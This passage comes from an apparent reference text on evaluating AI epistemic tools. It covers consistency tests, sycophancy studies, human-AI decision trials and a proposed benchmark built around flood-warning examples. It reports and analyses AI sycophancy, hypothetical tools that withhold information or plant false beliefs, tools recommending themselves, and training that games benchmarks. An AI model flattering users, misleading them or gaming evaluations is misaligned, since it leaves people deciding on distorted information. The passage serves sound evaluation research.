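Yuan and colleagues had more success by training a small language model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. This cut violations by 82–90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%, compared with 9.3%. A language model without this training made the forecasts perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate, so an evaluator who scored only consistency would have preferred it to the more accurate trained model.

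### Grading the aims themselves

None of these tests checks whether the decision-maker is pursuing the right aims. Simon and Siebert addressed part of that question in *ChatGPT vs. Experts* by grading lists of objectives that an AI had written for organizations. They used nine criteria from Ralph Keeney, a pioneer of choosing objectives before comparing options. Keeney also wrote one of the six papers they used for comparison and commented on two of the AI's lists, though he was not an author of the study.

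Each of the six papers contained a list of objectives that experienced analysts had developed for a decision, such as how to evacuate large buildings or which early-stage drugs to fund. Simon and Siebert asked GPT-4o mini for two lists for each decision, one using a short prompt and one using a prompt that explained the nine criteria. They each scored all 12 lists independently from 1 to 7, then agreed on joint scores and had at least one author from each original paper review them.

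| Criterion | What it requires | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Everyone involved can follow the objectives | 6.25 |
| Controllable | The choice can affect each objective | 5 |
| Measurable | Each objective has a clear measure | 5 |
| Operational | The necessary information is obtainable | 5 |
| Essential | Every objective on the list is needed | 3 |
| Nonredundant | Nothing counts twice | 3 |
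| Complete | Nothing important is missing | 2.75 |
| Decomposable | Each objective can be judged separately | 2.75 |
| Concise | Similar objectives are grouped together | 2 |

Most objectives were reasonable individually, but the lists were poor as a whole. For evacuating buildings, the AI produced 20 objectives each time and still left out the risks to rescuers. Many of the objectives across the lists were "means objectives", which matter only because they help to achieve something else. A self-driving car's response time, for example, matters mainly because it affects safety.

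Scoring a means objective alongside the objective it serves can change a decision by counting the same thing twice. Suppose evacuation plan A gets 8 points for safety and 4 for cost, while plan B gets 6 and 7. Plan B wins by 13 to 12. If we add "minimize evacuation time", which matters here only for safety, and plan A gets 8 points for it and plan B gets 6, plan A wins by 20 to 19. Either scoring system could produce consistent choices, so a test like Helzner's would not detect the double-counting.

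Explaining the criteria to the AI and telling it to avoid means objectives barely helped. Of the 54 pairs of scores, 15 improved and six got worse. For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert also gave it Keeney's tips for thinking of objectives and an expert critique of its first attempt. The lists shrank to six objectives, and their scores for avoiding redundancy rose from 2 and 2.5 to 5. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 for one decision but fell from 5 to 4.5 for the other. The experts who wrote the critiques deserve some of the credit for the improvements.

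Keeney thought both lists he saw were better than most individuals could create, but that neither was fit for a serious analysis. Nobody scored lists by ordinary people, so the study can't test his first claim. The study also used a small model that is now old, although Simon and Siebert report similar problems with the other models they tried. The method needs no outcomes, but its completeness score relies heavily on an expert list, which serves as a kind of answer key.

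### Consistently wrong

According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a decision-maker who passes a full consistency test is acting as if they had some set of beliefs and utilities. For probabilities, this follows from a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which shows that a bettor can guarantee a profit against the decision-maker's probabilities if, and only if, no coherent set of beliefs could produce them. Similar theorems cover choices. Andrews warns, however, that the beliefs and utilities "could be terrible".

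A forecaster in a town that floods one night in ten might say every night that the chance of a flood is 90% and the chance of no flood is 10%. The two figures add up to 100%, so no bettor can guarantee a profit from them. But the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.73, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, and an official who trusted the forecasts would evacuate the town every night.

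Weak models can be highly consistent too. In an experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), which Andrews describes, GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods at varying prices. It averaged above 0.997 on an index where 1 means perfectly consistent, and scored higher than people did in comparable experiments. This doesn't make GPT-3.5 a better guide to spending money than a person. Andrews also notes that tests with more goods and budgets might be harder to pass.

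Failing a test can be more informative than passing one. If two forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, whatever happens later. If a set of choices fails, no single set of beliefs and utilities can account for all of them, provided that the decision-maker's information and aims stayed the same throughout. Andrews therefore recommends giving a model one fixed role for each batch of questions, since different choices would be reasonable if it were asked to act first as a cautious pensioner and then as a young investor.

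Even a clear failure counts against a decision-maker only if the standard is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls expected utility the orthodox theory, but some decision theorists reject it, and it has respectable rivals. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely.

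This preference is reasonable under a rival theory, maxmin expected utility, in which people consider a range of probabilities and choose the option with the best worst case. If the second urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70% red, a bet on either colour has a worst-case chance of winning of 30%, compared with 50% for the first urn. Someone who follows this rule is hard to exploit, because they would buy a ticket paying $1 on either colour from the second urn for no more than 30 cents and sell one for no less than 70 cents.

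Helzner's method could be adapted to maxmin, though with some technical difficulty. The method needs a single number for each option, so it could not be adapted to theories such as the philosopher Isaac Levi's, in which some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to one another. The urn results also cannot show whether GPT-4o or Claude disliked unknown odds. A model that disliked them might get a high α, with the dislike showing up as pessimistic beliefs about those urns, or a low α, as if it had chosen at random.

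## A benchmark for AI epistemic tools

Evaluators need more than consistency tests to judge AI epistemic tools, which are AI systems meant to help people form accurate beliefs or reason well. Examples include forecasting assistants and programs that check whether a report's sources support its claims. Researchers have proposed several broader benchmarks for such tools and built parts of some.

### Existing proposals

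*Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, which researches how to prepare for advanced AI, proposes a public set of "epistemic virtue evals" with regular rankings of the main AI systems. One test would score a system's stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule. Others would change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. To check for bias towards a system's developer, for example, an evaluator could describe a safety incident at that company, then the same incident at a rival, and compare the verdicts. Changing the user's stated opinion would similarly test for sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when it should disagree.

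The sketch also includes a penalty for evasive hedging. A flood assistant that says "conditions may or may not deteriorate" can never be wrong, but it doesn't help an official decide what to do. An honest estimate of "about 10%" also expresses uncertainty, but an official can act on it and an evaluator can score it. Forethought suggests a "pedantic mode" for users who need very precise statements. To test this mode, a program would list every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and check each one against sources.

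*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) distinguishes honesty about uncertainty from accuracy. A model that guesses well is often right, but it isn't being honest about what it knows if it always sounds certain. A wrong answer may be entirely honest if the model said it was unsure.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that tools may go wrong where the truth is hard to check. Developers can compare a forecasting tool's predictions with what later happens, but they have no similar way to tell whether a new account of a philosophical problem has clarified it or merely satisfied its readers. If they train a tool on what people find helpful, it may become better at persuading people than at finding the truth, without anyone noticing. People's early trust could also make a mediocre tool hard to replace, especially if it recommends itself over its rivals.

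In the Google paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) say that AI systems should demonstrate competence, behave honestly and explain their conclusions in a way that lets others prove them wrong. They suggest that a system should be able to state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. An evaluator could then supply a case that meets those conditions and check whether the conclusion changes.

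Some tests already exist. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao et al., 2026) introduces SeekBench, which tests whether AI search agents base their reasoning on evidence, recover from poor search results and recognise when they have enough evidence to answer. The tests revealed weaknesses that scores based only on final answers had missed.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* lists seven ways an AI can fail to seek the truth, such as hiding its confusion or repeating common wisdom, and reports promising measures for six of them. These measures were largely unrelated. About half the time, training a model to do better on one measure either failed to improve its score on another or lowered it. Instructions that made models better at forecasting did not tend to make them better at reviewing academic papers. The work is preliminary, but it is a reason not to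 combine the measures into a single "truth-seeking" score.

Most of these tests examine what the AI system says or does. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests also testing users, by checking whether they answer questions better or worse after discussing related topics with the AI.

### What a sycophancy score measures

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions and measured how they affected its sycophancy. In one test, users stated an opinion, and in another, a user repeatedly challenged the model's factual answers.

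| Instructions | Agreed with the user's opinion | Correct after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Naveed and Fain then had 398 people discuss policy questions or improve their own emails with one of these assistants or a mildly sycophantic one. People found the accurate assistant less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, although the quality of their finished emails didn't clearly differ. A benchmark based on user satisfaction would have ranked the most accurate assistant last.

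Another common measure is the flip rate, or how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that it depends heavily on the wording of the objection. They replayed conversations about 240 moral questions with and without a line of pushback, and measured how much more often each model changed its verdict when the pushback was included. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. Across ten models, rankings based on the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01.

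Pushback had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model was close to undecided than on those where it always gave the same answer, so a benchmark of easy questions would make most models look firm. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the SycEval benchmark, adds that SycEval changes the timing and strength of the pushback together, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

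Changing an answer can also be the right thing to do. Suppose a model is 70% confident in a yes-or-no answer, and a user who is right on such questions 80% of the time disagrees for unrelated reasons. The odds that the model is right become

(0.7 × 0.2)/(0.3 × 0.8) = 0.58

which is a probability of 37%, so the model should switch. If the user is right only 60% of the time, the probability is 61%, and the model should keep its answer but sound less sure. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *BASIL*, developed a way to separate sycophantic changes of belief from rational ones like these.

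Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, counts two kinds of error. A false reversal spoils correct work after a mistaken complaint, and a missed correction leaves an error in place after a valid one. Bui combines them as

balanced accuracy = (1 − false reversal rate + successful correction rate)/2

A model that never gives way to complaints and one that always does both score 0.5. If every complaint in the test were mistaken, the model that never gives way would get a perfect score.

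Bui also found a way to reduce false reversals without making models resist valid corrections. Before reading the user's reply, the model writes down its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence. On a set of very hard academic questions, this cut false reversals by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 70% to 15% and raised its final accuracy from 28% to 44%. Gemini 4.0 Argon's false reversal rate was already low and fell only from 7.5% to 6.2%. Writing the same record after reading the reply gave very little of the benefit.

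### Does sycophancy make decisions worse?

A sycophantic tool can mislead people without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. If someone guesses "numbers that go up by two", a chatbot that offers 8-10-12 as the next example supports the guess without testing it. Of the people who used an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sets of even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident.

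Even a perfectly logical person can make this mistake if they assume the examples are a fair sample. Suppose half of a tool's users believe one rule and half believe another, and the tool shows each user examples generated by the rule they already believe. After enough examples, everyone is almost certain of their rule, but no more people are right than before.

Other evidence is more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned no AI, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one before making their final choice.

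The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since it gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. But talking to it reduced the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias. The more sycophantic version moderated people's choices less, and results with it did not clearly differ from results without AI. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the effect of AI advice, 82% expected it to push people further apart. An evaluator who read only the transcripts might have wrongly predicted the same.

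The effect may depend on the topic. In experiments on personal conflicts, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic answers made people surer they were right and less willing to make peace. But it compared sycophantic answers with non-sycophantic ones, not with having no AI, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without the tool.

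People's opinions of a tool are also a poor guide to how it affects what they do. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. Yet their donations to charity were much the same whether they had advice from an AI, a person or neither.

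### The tool alone and the person with the tool

Evaluators can't rely on the tool's own performance either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median reasoning score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it gained almost nothing from a tool that seemed to perform better than they did.

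The opposite can happen too. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested an AI system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Before the study began, five experts rated every possible treatment for six complex cases. Physicians chose a top-rated treatment in 47.1% of decisions without AI and 56.3% with a recommendation. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%.

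Physicians who used the tool did better than physicians without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. They clearly did much better than the tool alone. When its advice was poor, they often chose a treatment close to the one it recommended, and their choice was usually better than the recommendation.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios, some of them using a language model. The researchers inspected 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information (Nature Asia, 2026). A benchmark that gives the model a complete description of the patient can't detect this problem.

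### A proposed design

The following design is this reference's own proposal. Researchers have tried many of its parts separately, but nobody has tested them together.

Each case would be a decision with stated options, information and payoffs, and with probabilities the evaluator can calculate. Simulators that can re-run the future with new random seeds could supply many of these cases. Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks would also work. In one, participants see a piece of evidence, update a probability and earn $3 if their answer is within five percentage points of the correct figure, so their pay doesn't depend on a lucky outcome.

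People would first record a probability and a choice without help. This step may change how they use the tool, so a random share of them would skip it, and the evaluator would check whether the results differ. The evaluator would then randomly assign people to one of three groups and also run the tool by itself.

| Condition | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Person without the tool | Whether the tool improves decisions |
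| Person with the tool | How well people decide when they use it |
| Person with a degraded version | How much depends on the quality of its information |
| Tool without a person | Whether people improve on the tool or hold it back |

The degraded version would look and sound like the real tool but give worse information. In the 2023 forecasting experiment, even a deliberately flawed assistant reduced people's average error, so a gain over having no tool doesn't prove that the advice was good. One physician in the sepsis study said the AI made them think longer because it felt as if someone was watching. A tool with no useful information might have the same effect.

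In some cases, the tool would make a mistake that a careful person could catch. For example, it might report that the river is low while a photograph in the same file shows water near the top of the levee. Mistakes that nobody could catch would be less useful for testing judgement, because trusting the tool would still be the sensible choice.

The mistakes also need to be fairly rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, the supposed AI was right in the first 10 cases, which established trust, and wrong in 12 of the next 40. People who notice that a tool is wrong this often may stop behaving as they would with a good one. A benchmark could give each person one or two mistakes in 50 cases and vary the mistakes from person to person so that the result doesn't depend on a single case.

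For each choice, the evaluator would calculate

shortfall = expected payoff of the best choice − expected payoff of the person's choice

The best choice is the one that makes the best use of all the information the person and the tool have between them, which is a version of the rational benchmark. For beliefs, the evaluator can score a forecast *q* by (*q* − *p*)², without using the outcome, if re-runs have established the true probability *p*. With real events, the evaluator would use a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, over many questions.

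Records of what people looked at and asked for would help explain poor results but wouldn't count toward the score, since people can fake a careful search. Most of the scoring would be arithmetic. If graders had to judge anything, such as what an answer implied, the evaluator would hide the outcomes from them.

### Three flood tools

In the town with a 10% flood risk, evacuating costs 20 and staying costs 100 if the river floods. Suppose three AI tools can read the upstream gauge. Tool X reports the reading and leaves the decision to the official, who uses the reading correctly. Tool Y persuades every official to stay, and tool Z persuades every official to evacuate.

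| Tool | Officials who follow its recommendation | Average loss if the river floods | Average loss if it doesn't | Expected loss | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Makes no recommendation | 36 | 2 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Y | 100% | 100 | 0 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Z | 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 14.6 |

A measure of agreement gives Y and Z perfect scores and has nothing to count for X. Ranked by outcome, Z comes first on average in a flood year, although X ties with it in the 80% of floods that follow a high reading. Y comes first in a dry year. Ranked by expected loss, X comes first whether or not the river floods.

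An official without any tool would stay, with an expected loss of 10. Compared with that, X lowers the expected loss by 4.6, Y leaves it unchanged and Z raises it by 10.

Y also shows why the shortfall has to take account of the tool's information. An official who knows only the 10% forecast is right to stay, so if the shortfall were based on that information alone, it would be zero for Y's users, just as it is for X's. But Y had access to a gauge reading that would have saved its users 4.6 on average, and didn't pass it on.

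Measuring beliefs can reveal further harm. Suppose Y convinces officials that a flood is impossible. Their expected Brier score is then 0.10, compared with 0.09 for an official who puts the chance at 10% and 0.062 for one who uses the gauge. The false belief doesn't change the decision to stay, but it could affect decisions about cheaper precautions.

Using expected losses also reduces the number of cases needed. X's average lead over Y reaches two standard errors after about 100 independent towns if the evaluator compares actual losses, but after about 20 if the evaluator scores each choice by its expected loss given the gauge reading.

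For a degraded version of X, the evaluator could shuffle the gauge readings between days. Officials who trusted the shuffled readings would evacuate on a random 17% of days, with an expected loss of 11.7. The expected loss with the real gauge is 6.3 lower than this but only 4.6 lower than with no gauge, because trusting shuffled readings is worse than having none. Evaluators should therefore measure a tool's benefit against the group without a tool. The comparison with the degraded version shows how much people respond to the tool's output, including when they shouldn't.

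### Who chooses the payoffs and probabilities?

As with medical tests, evaluators should agree on a range of payoffs with the people affected and report where the ranking would change. With the flood loss fixed at 100, X is the best tool at any evacuation cost between about 2.4 and 47, provided officials adjust their decisions to the cost. Outside that range, the reading can't change the right choice, so X ties with Y or Z. The order of Y and Z is less secure, because Z is better than Y if evacuating costs less than 10.

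Probabilities are harder to establish outside simulations. In the sepsis study, experts rated the treatments in advance, which keeps luck out of the scores. But physicians without AI chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each case. Experienced doctors evidently disagree, so another panel might have given different ratings. Evaluators could use two independent panels and check whether both rank the tools the same way. They could also ask the experts for probabilities and compare those with similar patients' outcomes.

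### Gaming the benchmark

Developers are likely to train their tools to do whatever the benchmark rewards. If it rewards firmness, tools may become stubborn, so the cases should include both valid and mistaken objections. Evasive hedging would be less of a problem than in a test of the tool's own statements, because the benchmark scores the user's forecast and choice. A tool that says conditions "may or may not deteriorate" gets no credit unless this improves the user's forecast or choice.

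A tool could also mislead people into making good choices. After a high gauge reading, the chance of a flood is 47%, and the official should evacuate. If a tool reports a 90% chance, the official will still evacuate, so the choice has no shortfall. But if the official believes the tool, their forecast gets a penalty of (0.90 − 0.47)² = 0.18. Evaluators should report separate scores for choices and beliefs, so that they can detect false beliefs even when the choices are good.

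Replacing human users with AI models would be cheaper, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes an attempt to measure how much an answer helped another model predict related facts. The results varied with the model making the predictions and did not correlate with a popular ranking of AI systems. An AI judge of answers to difficult conceptual questions did better, with scores that had a correlation of 0.595 with people's judgements. But it's unclear whether that correlation would hold once developers trained models to score well with the judge.

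Forethought recommends varying the methods from time to time. Evaluators could also keep their cases secret and replace them regularly, which simulators make fairly easy. Neither step would fix a benchmark that rewards the wrong thing. For instance, if the payoffs left out the harm done by frightening people, a tool could learn to frighten them whenever that led to better choices.

### Cost and users' own skills

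Studies with people need many decisions. The sepsis study was too small to confirm its gain of about nine percentage points over physicians without AI. A study would need about 460 independent decisions in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of that size. It would need more decisions if the same doctors and cases appear repeatedly.

The general public is easier to recruit. Conlon and Schwardmann collected about 15,100 decisions in ten days, although the median participant took an hour. Evaluators could use simulated users to find obvious faults before a study like this, but shouldn't rely on simulations for the final result. Bean and colleagues concluded that simulated conversations failed to predict the problems real users encountered.

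A tool can also improve today's decisions while weakening people's own judgement. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define separate effects for first use, regular use and losing access to the tool. Suppose officials have these expected losses:

| Experience with the tool | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Never used it | 12 |
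| Using it for the first time | 8 |
| Still using it after a year | 6 |
| Used it for a year, then lost it | 15 |

The immediate gain is 4, and regular use adds another 2, for a total of 6. But officials who lose the tool after a year do worse by 3 than those who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the skilling effect, which would be positive if using the tool had taught people something.

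Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over time. Their proposed trial would assign some people to use the tool throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. They designed it for tools that stay the same and make a single recommendation, so evaluators would have to adapt it for chatbots. A simpler version would take the tool away for the last few cases. That might reveal a quick loss of skill, but Marchal and colleagues warn that the effects could take years to appear, and AI may change too fast for the results of such a long study to stay relevant.

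### Questions with no checkable answer

The proposed benchmark can't calculate a shortfall for questions that have no answer key and no agreed payoffs, and some of these questions are important. Forethought gives the example of whether digital minds are conscious. If a tool subtly misled people about this, they might neglect beings that can suffer, or hand over the future to machines that feel nothing.

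Evaluators could still swap the user's opinion or the organisation named and see whether the tool's answer changes. They could also check whether a model's starting belief predicts which way that belief will change. If the model reasons well, the starting belief shouldn't predict this, because the model should already have allowed for any change it could expect. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* uses this rule to measure confirmation bias, the tendency of a model's reasoning to strengthen whatever it already believed. Evaluators can run this test without knowing the correct answers, but a model that ignores all evidence would pass it, because its beliefs would never change.

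The rule is less useful for judging the effect on users. People in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment predictably moved away from their first leaning after talking to the ordinary chatbot, yet they became more accurate where accuracy was measurable. Their first leanings may have been too strong.

Evaluators can sometimes test whether an explanation has clarified something or only satisfied people. A week after reading it, people could try a new problem that depends on the distinction it explains. If they do no better than people who never read it, it probably didn't clarify much, however highly they rated it. This would work for a point of statistics or law, where the new problem has a known answer, but for many philosophical questions no such problem exists.

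Evaluators could also study which kinds of argument lead people to the truth on questions that experts can answer but participants can't easily check, and then favour tools that use those arguments on harder questions. This assumes that the same arguments work on both kinds of question. Good forecasting and good reviewing didn't go together in the tests of truth-seeking, so a high score on questions experts can answer should not count as evidence that a tool is reliable on harder ones until someone has shown a connection.
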